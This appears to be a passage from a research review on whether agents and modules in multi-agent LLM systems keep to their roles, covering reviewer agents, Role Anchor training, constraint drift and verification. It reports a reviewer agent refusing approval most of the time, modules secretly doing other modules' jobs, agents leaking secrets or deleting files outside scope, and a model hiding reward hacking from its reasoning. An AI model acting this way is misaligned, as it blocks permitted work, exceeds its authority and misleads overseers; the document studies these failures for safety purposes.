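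Most of the evidence points to the reviewer. In runs that began with a wrong answer, the team with roles submitted an average of 1.27 answers, compared with 3.20 for the team without roles. In 84 of its 316 failed runs, the team with roles submitted nothing, and the evaluator graded it once at the end. The prompt forbade the reviewer to approve straight after a "fail", but that explains only 19 percent of its refusals. In later cycles where it was free to approve, it still refused 75 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the third agent in the other team, probably because it had been told to look for flaws.

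To test this explanation, the researchers kept the role prompts word for word but submitted the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. Recovery rose from 0.198 to 0.613, which was not detectably different from the 0.549 reached by the team without roles on the same problems. The researchers ran this test once, with gemma-4 on 400 problems, and the reported rates imply that only about 90 of those began with a wrong answer. The rise in recovery is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but other models might behave differently.

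A second analysis cut short each run of the team without roles, so that it had received no more verdicts than the team with roles. The gap in recovery then disappeared, with a difference of 0.9 points in favour of roles (95% interval −1.4 to 3.3). This comparison is crude, because a run that stops after a single "fail" can't recover. Correcting a recording error in the scoring would raise the difference to 2.9 points, a small but statistically significant advantage for roles. The team with roles may therefore make slightly better use of each verdict, though it receives far fewer.

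With gemma-4, the version without roles or feedback recovered only 5.1 percent of the time, mostly because it kept repeating the same answer. Role prompts often include a slot for feedback, so a researcher who deletes the whole prompt also deletes the feedback. Someone who compared only this version with the prompted team would conclude that roles help a team recover, even though this version also lacks feedback.

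### Roles built into the message format

Message formats enforced the roles. The planner's format had no answer field, so the planner never stated a final answer, but it could still solve the problem inside its plan. A language model that judged a sample of first cycles found no real division of labour in 7 to 19 percent of them, depending on which model played the agents.

The formats also made the reviewer less strict. With Llama-3.3, whose prompted reviewer hardly ever approved anything, recovery rose from 1.4 to 13.9 percent. Overall accuracy didn't improve, though. It changed by −2.3 points for gemma-4, −0.5 for gpt-oss and +1.8 for Llama-3.3, and only the drop for gemma-4 was statistically significant. Agents sometimes broke the format, and 8 to 17 percent of runs used up their retries and never finished. If those runs are left out, enforcement seems to help all three models, but this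 ignores the runs that enforcement kept from finishing.

So role fidelity and good results did not always go together, for at least three reasons. First, the same model plays every agent, so the team has the same abilities whether or not the planner solves the problem itself. In a module network, by contrast, a `count` module that can only add up numbers depends on `find` for all its information. Second, the executor receives the original problem and can ignore the plan. Third, the collapse measure doesn't track whether the executor does so.

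The roles also affect what feedback the team gets, not just who does which work. By following its instructions, the reviewer left the team without feedback, which affected the results much more than the division of labour did.

The third reason is specific to the experiment. Its evaluator always has the right answer, and a wrong submission only uses up one of six cycles, so caution can bring little benefit. If a submission were a payment or a change to a live database, a reviewer that refused most of the time might be worth having, but the study doesn't measure that benefit.

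### Checking each message against a contract

Outside such controlled tests, prompted agents don't reliably keep to their roles. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined more than 1,600 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and found failures that included agents disobeying their role instructions. In *ATC* (2026), Maliha, Pramanik and Jha report that the main categories of failure included misalignment between agents and failures to verify the work, and they propose checking every message before the other agents see it.

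Their method, Agent Trajectory Control, gives each role a contract that lists what the agent must do and must not do. A verifier may check a result, for example, but may not start planning. Maliha and colleagues call any breach "role drift", although it requires no training and can happen in a single message. They measure it with a score,

$$E = \alpha D^{\text{out}} + \beta D^{\text{leak}} + \gamma D^{\text{ling}} + \delta D^{\text{logic}}.$$

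The first two terms use an encoder that turns the message into a vector. Each role has its own set of directions in the same space, built from a description and examples of the role. $D^{\text{out}}$ measures the part of the vector that lies outside the agent's own directions, and $D^{\text{leak}}$ measures the part that lies along other roles' directions. $D^{\text{ling}}$ measures kinds of speech that the role doesn't allow, such as delegating. $D^{\text{logic}}$ counts broken clauses of the contract.

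In a pilot study, the researchers sorted messages with a fixed rubric. Messages in which an agent broke its role averaged 0.57, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.31 on the four terms of the score. With weights of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.75, the weighted sum is 1.47, compared with 0.36 for messages in which the agent kept its role. The first two terms tended to rise together, which suggests that agents who leave their own role usually take on another agent's job.

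When a message falls outside its role, the method calculates the nearest vector that fits the role, has a language model rewrite the message to match that vector, and scores the new version. It doesn't need access to the agents' internals, so it works with models available only through an API.

The hardest test used twelve agents from at least five model families on EntCollabBench, a benchmark of office workflows in which agents have different permissions. With role prompts alone, 67.4 percent of messages fitted their role and the team completed 59.2 percent of the tasks. A fixed order of communication raised these figures to 78.2 and 66.8 percent, and contract checking raised them to 93.5 and 76.4 percent. When the researchers told an agent to do another agent's job, the team with contract checking completed 70.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 57.9 percent for the team with a fixed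 order.

Here, unlike in the mathematics experiment, better role fidelity went with better results. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. When a workflow requires approval from a particular agent, acting without authority can be a failure, whereas in a mathematics problem only the answer counts. The agents also ran on different models, so it could matter which agent did which job. Part of the gain may instead come from the second attempt a message gets when a model rewrites and rechecks it. An automated judge decided which messages fitted their role, so the accuracy of the 93.5 percent figure depends on how well that judge agrees with people.

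Maliha and colleagues note that a message can fit its role and still be wrong or unsafe. It can also misrepresent how the agent reached its conclusion. For example, if a verifier drafts a new plan and bases its verdict on that plan, the rewriting step may remove the plan but keep the verdict, leaving a record in which the agent appears only to have verified.

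## Language-model modules trained together on the final answer

Message formats and contract checks don't change the agents' weights. Developers can also train a team's agents together, usually by reinforcement learning. The system attempts each question several times, and training makes the outputs of successful attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, every agent receives it, whichever one did the work. This recreates the pressure that let `find` do the job of `filter`, and language models are far better at doing each other's jobs than those modules were.

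Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, measured how joint training affected two small systems. They found a problem they call role drift, in which a module departs from its assigned role during training while the system's accuracy stays the same or rises.

### A reader and a decomposer

The first system answers yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia. One language model turns the question into a search query, a keyword search fetches a passage, and a second language model, the reader, gives the answer. The reader is supposed to answer from the passage, not from memory. Both models are 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The keyword search stays fixed during training and sometimes returns the wrong passage, so the reader can sometimes answer more accurately from memory.

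In the second system, a decomposer splits a question into simpler ones and a solver answers them in order. For "What is the population of the country where Mount Everest is located?", the decomposer should first ask which country Mount Everest is in, then "What is the population of #1?", where #1 stands for the solver's first answer. If the decomposer writes "Nepal" in place of #1, it has done part of the solver's job. It can easily do this because it also receives the supporting passages. The decomposer has 7 billion parameters and the solver only half a billion. Cao and colleagues chose a weak solver both to imitate systems in which a strong model plans for one that is cheaper to run and to increase the pressure to drift from the assigned roles.

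### Swapped passages and planted answers

To test the reader, Cao and colleagues replaced its passages with ones that implied the opposite answer. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The real passages place both in California, and the altered ones place Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that relies on them should switch from yes to no. A reader that did not use the passages would answer correctly about 51 percent of the time. In a second test, the reader received an unrelated passage, which should leave it unable to answer.

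For the decomposer, they counted the sub-questions that contained an answer the solver should have found. They also removed all passages to see whether the system was answering from memory. The table gives averages over three runs near the end of training, with and without Role Anchor, their method for preventing drift.

| Measure | Final-answer reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader:** accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
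| Accuracy with swapped passages (higher is more faithful) | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Accuracy with an unrelated passage (lower is more faithful) | 0.187 | 0.030 |
| **Decomposer:** accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Sub-questions containing an answer (lower is more faithful) | 0.596 | 0.143 |
| Accuracy without passages | 0.050 | 0.080 |

Without the anchor, accuracy rose in both systems while the modules departed from their assigned roles. The reader's score on swapped passages fell gradually from 0.86. The share of sub-questions in which the decomposer had planted an answer tripled from about 0.14 in a single pass through the training data. This share rose in all three runs, by a factor of two to five. Since the system failed without passages, the decomposer was evidently copying the answers from the passages rather than recalling them.

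Some of the reader's gain in accuracy from training could come from guessing more often. Random guessing would answer about half of all yes-or-no questions correctly, so a reader that scores 0.447 must often answer neither yes nor no, probably because its prompt tells it to say when the passages don't support an answer. With unrelated passages, guessing on 37 percent of the questions would be enough to score 0.187. The tests therefore show that the reader relies less on its passages, but not that it has switched to answering from memory.

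The count of planted answers also includes answers to intermediate steps. In one example, the question asks which county borders the one where Imperial is. The decomposer wrote "Pecos County, Texas" into two sub-questions but left the solver to name the neighbouring county. The rate of 0.596 therefore doesn't mean the decomposer solved 60 percent of the questions by itself.

### How Role Anchor works

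Role Anchor adds a penalty to the training objective. The penalty compares the module with itself under two prompts, a role prompt that describes the job and a neutral prompt that leaves out some or all of the role instructions. Like the loss for paired questions, it therefore needs no labels for the module's output.

Let $p(v \mid h, s)$ be the probability that the module writes token $v$ (a word or part of a word) after the text $h$, given the prompt $s$. The effect of the role prompt on that token is

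$$u(h, v) = \log p(v \mid h, s_{\text{role}}) - \log p(v \mid h, s_{\text{neutral}}).$$

This is positive if the role prompt makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. Suppose the decomposer has written "What is the population of" and will continue with either "#1" or "Nepal". The numbers below are invented, and each cell gives the value for "#1" first.

| Situation | Neutral prompt | Role prompt | $u$ | Centred $u$ | Penalty |
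|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.41, −1.39 | 0.90, −0.90 | 0 |
| The role prompt loses its effect | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.80 |
| Behaviour shifts under both prompts | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1.39, −0.41 | 0.90, −0.90 | 0 |

The next step, centring, subtracts the average effect over a set $C$ of likely tokens:

$$\bar{u}(h, v) = u(h, v) - \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{v' \in C} u(h, v').$$

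Cao and colleagues used the five most likely tokens under the current model. Centring is necessary because adding the same amount to every token's $u$ changes nothing once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Such a shift can occur when training changes the module's default behaviour, as in the last row, where both values of $u$ are 0.98 higher than before training. The role prompt still multiplies the odds of "#1" over "Nepal" by six. Without centring, the penalty would be 0.96, and it would discourage changes in default behaviour that might be useful.

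Finally, the method compares the centred values with those of a frozen copy of the module from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the average squared difference:

$$L_{\text{role}} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{v \in C} \left(\bar{u}(h, v) - \bar{u}_{\text{frozen}}(h, v)\right)^2\right].$$

Training then maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the sum of the modules' penalties, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the anchor.

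Cao and colleagues prove that the penalty is zero exactly when each $u(h, v)$ equals its original value plus a constant that is the same for every token. The role prompt then still favours the same tokens over the same alternatives, by the same factors. The proof covers all tokens and texts, but training checks only five tokens at each position it visits.

A module can drift from its role even when the penalty is zero. In the last row of the example, the decomposer writes "Nepal" 60 percent of the time under the role prompt, up from 10 percent, with no penalty. This is possible because the anchor preserves only the difference between the module's behavior under the role prompt and under the neutral prompt, and the module can drift under both at once. This doesn't seem to have happened in the experiment, since the share of planted answers stayed at about 0.14. The penalty can also be too strict.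 If a module learned to do its job even under the neutral prompt, the role prompt would make less difference and the penalty would rise, even though the module was faithful.

What the anchor preserves depends on how the two decomposer prompts differ. Both ask for sub-questions and explain how to use #1. The role prompt adds an example and a warning against writing answers, so the anchor mostly preserves the effect of those additions. This suited the experiment because the warning described the shortcut learned during training.

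The method also assumes that the role prompt worked before training. Cao and colleagues checked this on the original models. Compared with the neutral prompt, the role prompt modestly raised the reader's score on swapped passages, from 0.580 to 0.659, and modestly lowered the share of planted answers, from 0.210 to 0.130. However, the reader's frozen copy was a later version that had already gone through supervised training and scored about 0.86, so the check doesn't show how much the role prompt contributed to that score.

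### How much of the gain was drift?

Training on the final answer raised the decomposer system's accuracy by 0.310 without the anchor and by 0.057 with it. Cao and colleagues report that the anchor removed 86 percent of the gain, with a spread of 19 points over the three runs. The average gains give about 82 percent (1 − 0.057/0.310). The figures differ because the 86 percent averages the share lost in each run. If the anchor cut one run's gain from 0.2 to 0 and another's from 0.4 to 0.1, the average share lost would be 87.5 percent, but the average gain would fall by 83 percent.

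Neither figure directly measures how much of the gain came from planted answers, because the anchor may also prevent useful learning. Results for different values of $\lambda$ suggest that it did. As the anchor became stronger, the share of planted answers fell almost steadily, but accuracy dropped at medium strengths and partly recovered at the highest. If accuracy had fallen only because there were fewer planted answers, it should have been lowest with the strongest anchor.

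The results for different anchor strengths also disagree with the main table. At the strength used for the main decomposer result, accuracy was 0.35 instead of 0.297, which would mean a loss of about 65 percent of the gain in the main experiment. The reader without an anchor scored 0.34 on accuracy and 0.75 on swapped passages, compared with 0.447 and 0.589 in the table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It affects one of the paper's more encouraging findings, that a weak anchor ($\lambda = 0.02$) improved both measures, to 0.41 and 0.90. An accuracy of 0.41 is higher than the 0.34 without an anchor in these results, but lower than the 0.447 in the table.

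With test sets of 176 and 200 questions, a single accuracy score has a standard error of nearly 0.04, so the 0.067 drop in the reader's accuracy with the anchor is uncertain. The changes in faithfulness, 0.28 for the reader and 0.45 for the decomposer, are much too large to be sampling noise.

Cao and colleagues argue that the anchor redirects learning instead of suppressing it. They defined a drift direction as the average weight update from the period when the unanchored modules drifted most. Unanchored updates had an alignment of 0.50 with this direction for the decomposer and 0.22 for the reader, while anchored updates had almost none. But the unanchored updates had to align somewhat with the drift direction because it is their own average. The anchored decomposer's successive updates were also almost unrelated to each other, which could equally mean that it had mostly stopped learning.

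The experiment shows that joint training can cause role drift that accuracy doesn't reveal, but it can't show how common this is. It covers two systems with small models, and it paired the decomposer with a solver that was too weak for many of the sub-questions. Planting answers should help less when the solver can find them itself, but Cao and colleagues didn't test a stronger solver.

### What other trained teams learn

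In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of team on mathematics and programming problems. In one, a generator writes an answer and an evaluator either accepts it or sends it back. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and separately trained weights for each role, accuracy on mathematics rose from 28.7 to 57.6 percent.

The evaluator had mainly learned to recognise answers cut off by the length limit. Among wrong first attempts, it rejected 683 of the 756 that were unfinished but 2 of the 99 that were finished. A fixed rule that sent back every unfinished attempt did about as well. The evaluator was useful, but it barely checked whether answers were correct. In one setting where all roles shared the same weights, however, the evaluator rejected 115 of 200 finished wrong answers. Zeng and colleagues trained each team only once,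 so some of these differences may be chance.

*Stronger-MAS* (2025) describes a planning agent and a tool-using agent that reached 96 percent accuracy on a path-finding task after joint training. When the researchers swapped the two trained models, accuracy fell to 6 percent. The agents had clearly learned different jobs, but the swap doesn't show that these were their assigned jobs. A decomposer that includes the answer in its output and a solver that copies it would probably also fail if swapped.

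Giving each agent separate credit doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes rewarding an agent according to how the result would change without its contribution. This helps when one agent does little and still shares the reward. But the decomposer would still earn credit for planting answers, because the weak solver needs them.

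### Visual agents that ignore what they crop

Some vision-language models can crop and enlarge parts of a picture before they answer. The cropping tool is fixed, and the trained model has to choose a region and use the resulting crop, much as the reader has to use its passage. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined correct answers on V\*, a benchmark about small objects in large photographs. For the model DeepEyes, only 57 percent of the correct answers came with a crop showing any of the objects in question. For Pixel-Reasoner, the figure was 43 percent.

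A crop can also show the right object without affecting the answer. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested this by replacing every crop a model requested with a random crop from the same picture. The table gives accuracy on V\*.

| Model | No cropping | Requested crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
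| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

DeepEyes did just as well with random crops. Qwen3-VL-8B and Mini-o3 did far worse, but the drop overstates how much they normally rely on cropping, because they often detected that the crop was wrong and kept requesting new ones until they ran out of attempts. Forcing them to answer at that point recovered only part of the loss.

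Wang and colleagues also compared the effects of real and random crops at the same point in a model's reasoning. They measured how far the probability of the right answer exceeded that of the most likely wrong one. For DeepEyes, this margin grew by 0.412 after a real crop and by 0.359 after a random one. Most of the increase therefore didn't depend on what the crop showed.

These tests examine models after training, so they can't establish that training caused the problem. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is rewarding only the final answer, but they present this as a hypothesis, and testing it would require training runs that differ only in the reward. They also cite *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), which attributes most of the improvement from such training to the model's own abilities rather than to better use of the tool.

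Hou and colleagues came closer to the comparison Wang and colleagues call for. When they rewarded only accuracy, their model gradually stopped using images in its reasoning. They then added a reward for useful crops, scored by another model that saw the question and the crop but not the reasoning. With this supervision of the intermediate step, average scores rose from the accuracy-only model's 67.5 to 69.7 on perception tasks and from 51.2 to 54.2 on reasoning tasks. The model also produced relevant crops more often than other agents did.

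*ViRA* (2026) trains on several versions of a picture that differ in the evidence they show and therefore in the right answer. Training thus includes something like the evidence swap, so a model that always gives the same answer can't be right on every version.

### When agents change the language between them

Research on language drift had found a similar problem several years earlier. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) connected a French-to-English translation model to an English-to-German one and trained the pair only on the quality of the German. The German's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the score for the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

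When they froze the first translator and trained only the second, the German score still reached 22.37, so about three quarters of the gain was possible without drift. They also tried rewarding the first translator for plausible English and for sentences that matched a picture of the scene. One version of these rewards gave scores of 26.24 for English and 27.86 for German, so keeping the English intelligible also improved the final translation.

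Drift can be much harder to see than bad English. In a game studied by Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it. In one experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture, so every message was good English and true. The success rates depended on which parts of the agents the researchers trained:

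| Trained parts | Listener trained with the speaker | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| The same and both agents' image networks | 96% | 88% |

In one game, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the trained listener picked the right one. The two agents had given the sentence a private meaning, much as a backwards digit reader and a matching adder can agree on the wrong digits. Testing the speaker with a different listener revealed this private meaning, but checking whether the message was true or contained a planted answer would not have revealed it.

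Training that rewards only the answer may also make a single model's written reasoning harder to read. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that such training does not limit how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas training on worked examples does. In their experiments with small models on school mathematics problems, the reasoning of Llama and Gemma models was harder for other models to follow after reward training than after training on worked examples. Qwen showed almost no difference, probably because it could already solve many of the problems.

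They also prove that limiting drift always limits the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning, so a model that becomes more certain of the right answer counts as drifting even if its reasoning stays readable. The theorem therefore doesn't show that readable reasoning must reduce accuracy, and the translators did better on German when they had to keep to English.

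## What the findings mean for safe systems built from parts

Some safety researchers want to build AI systems from parts with narrow jobs, so that people can check how a system reaches its results. An overseer could read the intermediate outputs to find the step that went wrong, and developers could test each part thoroughly on its own. Training could also reward each part for doing its own step well, which researchers call supervising the process instead of the outcome.

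Process supervision is most attractive for tasks whose outcomes nobody can score in time, such as planning research or reviewing the evidence on a medical treatment. It also reduces the incentive to mislead evaluators. A capable system rewarded for outcomes might mislead them to make its results look good, whereas a part rewarded only for finding relevant studies has much less to gain from doing so.

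These arguments all depend on each part doing the job named in its label. An overseer who reads the output of `find[dogs]` assumes that the module looked for dogs. A developer who tests the module separately assumes that it will do the same job inside the system. A process reward only helps if the part that receives it did the step itself.

End-to-end training can break this assumption even when the parts have sensible names. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, contains a network that people often call its world model. DeepMind trained that network to help the whole program choose good moves, so its internal states need not describe the board. Cao and colleagues point out that a vision module trained jointly with a robot's controller could stop estimating where objects are and output whatever coordinates make the controller succeed.

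*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), a research agenda for robots and other systems that act in the physical world, argues for building systems from parts because formally verifying a whole system at once is computationally intractable. It proposes assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each module gets a guarantee of the form "if the inputs satisfy A, the outputs satisfy B". If each module's B is what the next module needs to assume, the guarantees combine into one for the whole chain.

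Suppose a robot's planner provably keeps two metres away from every person on a list. If the vision module lists everyone nearby, the robot keeps that distance from everyone nearby. A computer can check the guarantee about the planner because it involves only geometry. The guarantee about the vision module also depends on whether the module uses the label "person" to represent actual people.

### A proof about "pedestrian"

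Formal verification can show that a network has some property on every possible input, which no finite set of tests can do. But someone has to state the property mathematically, and nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second network to get around this. If $f$ controls the car and $g$ detects stop signs, the property is

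$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate} \quad \text{for every picture } x.$$

Their tool turns both networks into one large formula, with a variable for the output of each neuron. A solver then searches for a picture on which $g$ outputs yes and $f$ doesn't slow the car down. If the solver proves that no such picture exists, the property holds.

The proof covers only what $g$ recognises as a stop sign. It is still worth something, because whenever the car fails to slow down, $g$ must have answered no. Therefore

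$$P(f \text{ does not slow down} \mid \text{stop sign}) \le P(g \text{ misses it} \mid \text{stop sign}).$$

If $g$ recognises 98 percent of the stop signs on real roads, the car slows down for at least 98 percent of them. The proof therefore reduces a question about the controller to one about the detector, which requires human-labelled pictures to answer.

Xie and colleagues advise training $g$ on different data from $f$ to avoid systematic errors. If neither network was trained on snow-covered signs, both may miss them, and the proof can still succeed. Xie and colleagues also suggest that regulators could supply standard detectors.

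Their experiments used very small networks. For ten types of German traffic sign, in 16 × 16 pixel images, the tool proved that every classifier gave the right class whenever the matching detector output yes. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case but one, where it timed out. Xie and colleagues attribute the success with traffic signs to the low resolution. Some detectors may instead have hardly ever output yes, since the property is trivially true of a detector that never does. Otherwise it would be surprising for two separately trained networks to give consistent outputs on every possible grid of pixels, most of which look like noise.

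In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the detector is part of the system being examined. The driving rules guarantee that the car stops whenever the "pedestrian" concept is on, even if the network has learned the wrong meaning for that concept. If the network reports every reason to stop as a red light, the guarantee still holds, because "pedestrian" is never on. Marconato and colleagues warn that wrong meanings undermine this kind of verification. They add that people readily trust concept names because names and meanings match in an ordinary logic program.

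Proofs of robustness don't guarantee that a module stays faithful to its role. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) extends such proofs, which show that small changes to an input can't change the output, to systems with learned concepts and fixed rules. A system could meet this standard even if its network consistently mistook pedestrians for red lights.

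*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) places systems on a scale by how they meet their requirements. At the weak end, developers train a network without any requirements and have to validate it from outside. Methods in the middle impose constraints during training, and architectures at the strong end build the requirements in. The driving predictor is near the strong end for the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian" but at the weak end for what counts as a pedestrian.

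### How rules get lost between agents

A system can also break a safety rule even when every part does its job, because some rules apply to the whole system and no single part is responsible for them. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) study how such rules weaken as agents summarise, delegate and pass on work, which they call constraint drift. Unlike role drift, constraint drift doesn't require training.

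The main example is a team of agents that fixes a bug in a private code repository. The user forbids deleting files outside one folder, but after one agent summarises the instructions, the next may read only "clean up irrelevant files". Permission to inspect a configuration file may become permission to edit it. An agent may also put a secret key into a message to another agent, and the final report to the user will still look fine.

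Li and colleagues used 4,979 recorded runs of agent teams from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks, to measure how much the final output hides. They calculated how often forbidden information would have appeared in each channel under different checks.

| Check | Final output | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Any channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
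| Final output only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Every channel | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

The second row follows partly from the method, because a filter on the final output can't change messages the agents have already sent. The informative figures are in the first row, where more than two thirds of the teams leaked something internally but only about a quarter leaked it in the final output. The third row shows what a filter could have removed from these recordings, not how the agents would have behaved with the filter in place. The study didn't test the rules about authority.

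Filtering every channel can also make a system useless. The strictest filter removed all the forbidden information, but it also removed every detail the final answers were allowed to include. A more selective filter kept all the permitted details but left forbidden information in 1.7 percent of runs.

As a general remedy, Li and colleagues propose storing each rule as a signed record with a scope, a version number and an expiry date. Before an agent takes a critical action, such as deleting a file, the system checks that the agent is working from the current rules, that it has the authority to act, and that the action's effects would break no rule. They show that under ideal conditions every critical action taken has passed these checks.

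One of those conditions is that the system correctly works out what each action does. A command that deletes a file gets through if the system doesn't recognise it as a deletion, just as the car's guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the network misclassifies as a red light. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system can miss side effects, and they don't claim to prove end-to-end safety.

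### What an argument by parts has to establish

Developers need to test each module on the inputs it will receive in the running system. On NLVR2, for example, testing `find[llamas]` on the word "llamas" alone would have missed the fault that appeared when the rest of the sentence influenced the module.

Such tests require many labels. If a module makes no mistakes on $n$ randomly chosen inputs, a developer can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 labelled outputs with no errors. A chain of five modules needs 15,000 labels, and even then the chain may fail on up to 0.5 percent of inputs. For comparison, the experts in the NLVR2 study labelled 536 examples. Changing one module also changes the inputs to later modules, so the earlier test results for those modules may no longer apply.

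The messages between modules also must not contain the answer that the next module is supposed to work out, as the decomposer's messages did. Limiting how much information a message can carry rarely prevents this by itself, because a yes-or-no answer needs only one bit, and almost any useful message has room for that.

Withholding the information from the sender is usually more practical. A decomposer without the passages could only put memorized information into its sub-questions. But the sub-questions might be worse, because it couldn't tailor them to what the passages contain. Strict message formats can cause problems too, since agents that repeatedly violate them may never finish.

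The system must also have no bypass, such as Layer-count's access to the picture on NLVR2. Replacing that module with a plain sum lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Where developers can't remove a bypass, they can estimate how much the system uses it by changing intermediate outputs, but each test requires an altered input for which someone knows the right answer.

Joint training makes all of these results outdated. The decomposer's behaviour changed so abruptly that even a test of the previous saved version would have been misleading. Developers would have to repeat the tests for every version they intend to use. If they also use the scores to choose between versions, the tests gradually become part of the training and need new labelled examples.

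Role Anchor could reduce the drift, but it requires access to a module's weights and token probabilities, so it can't be used on models available only through an API. Keeping the modules frozen avoids the drift but gives up whatever joint training would have added, which was about a quarter of the gain for the pair of translators.

### Can imperfect parts still help an overseer?

An overseer doesn't need perfectly faithful modules, because a trace that is right most of the time may reveal many mistakes that can't be seen from the answer alone. Role drift is one such mistake. Cao and colleagues could count the planted answers because the decomposer passed readable questions to a separate solver. The same shortcut would have been much harder to find in a single network.

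This is a good reason to build systems from parts, but it doesn't guarantee that they are safe. Cao and colleagues knew which shortcut to look for. An overseer who doesn't know this may trust a clear trace too much, as the crowd workers' poor predictions about Hu's 2018 network suggest. A developer can test whether a trace helps by comparing how many failures overseers catch with and without it on the same cases.

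A system with many parts can also be harder to understand than a single network. Developers who have thoroughly tested a single network under the conditions in which people will use it may predict its failures better than those of a program with thousands of steps. This favours testing outcomes where they are easy to observe. Such testing helps less with a plan that takes ten years to fail, or in conditions the tests didn't cover.

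### The price of strict roles

Keeping modules to their roles often lowers accuracy, and developers who compete on a single score will be tempted to train all the modules together. Cao and colleagues reply that some of the lost accuracy was fragile. A reader that answers from memory does well only while its memory agrees with the documents, and people add a document search for the cases where memory is out of date. They argue that developers should decide which source the system relies on, and that training with a reward for correct answers implicitly determines this instead.

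Their figures allow a rough estimate of when the stricter reader pays off. It scored 0.067 lower on ordinary questions and 0.280 higher when the passage contradicted what had been true. If a share $q$ of questions is of the second kind, the stricter reader is better overall when

$$0.280\,q > 0.067\,(1 - q),$$

that is, when $q$ is above about 19 percent. This is crude, because the two tests used different passages and the smaller difference is itself uncertain. It does suggest that a system whose documents rarely change would lose accuracy by holding the reader to its role. The developer might still accept the loss in order to know where the answers come from.

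Separate parts can also be cheaper. A company that builds a robot arm can combine a general vision model with a general control model and share the cost of training them with many other customers. This gives the company a reason to leave the models as they are, at least until fine-tuning them together becomes cheap.

### Penalising what a model writes

Pressure on intermediate outputs may change what a system reports without changing what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which this seems to have happened. A penalty for reward hacking (scoring well through a shortcut the developers didn't intend) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

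Over the run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the penalty suppressed the mentions, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which might have increased anyway. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The effect may be weaker in other companies' models, because Gemini models generally have more control over what they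 write in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, as Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

When one network produces both written reasoning and an answer, it can take a shortcut and leave it out of the text. A module's output is different because later steps may have nothing else to work from. If `count` only adds up the probabilities from `find`, correcting the output of `find` can change the answer. On DROP, scoring the outputs of two modules greatly improved answers to new types of question, so the scoring evidently changed what the system did there.

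This advantage disappears when later steps have another source of information. For example, training the decoder on GQA's scene graphs could correct the boxes it reported without changing the reasoning, much as Google's penalty changed the text.

Even a message that the next module needs can contain information that a check misses. If training penalises the decomposer for writing "Nepal", it may learn to write "the country between India and Tibet" instead. The solver would still get the answer, but a count of planted names would fall to zero. To detect this, developers would need a test that the penalty doesn't cover, such as having people judge whether a sub-question gives away the answer in other words.
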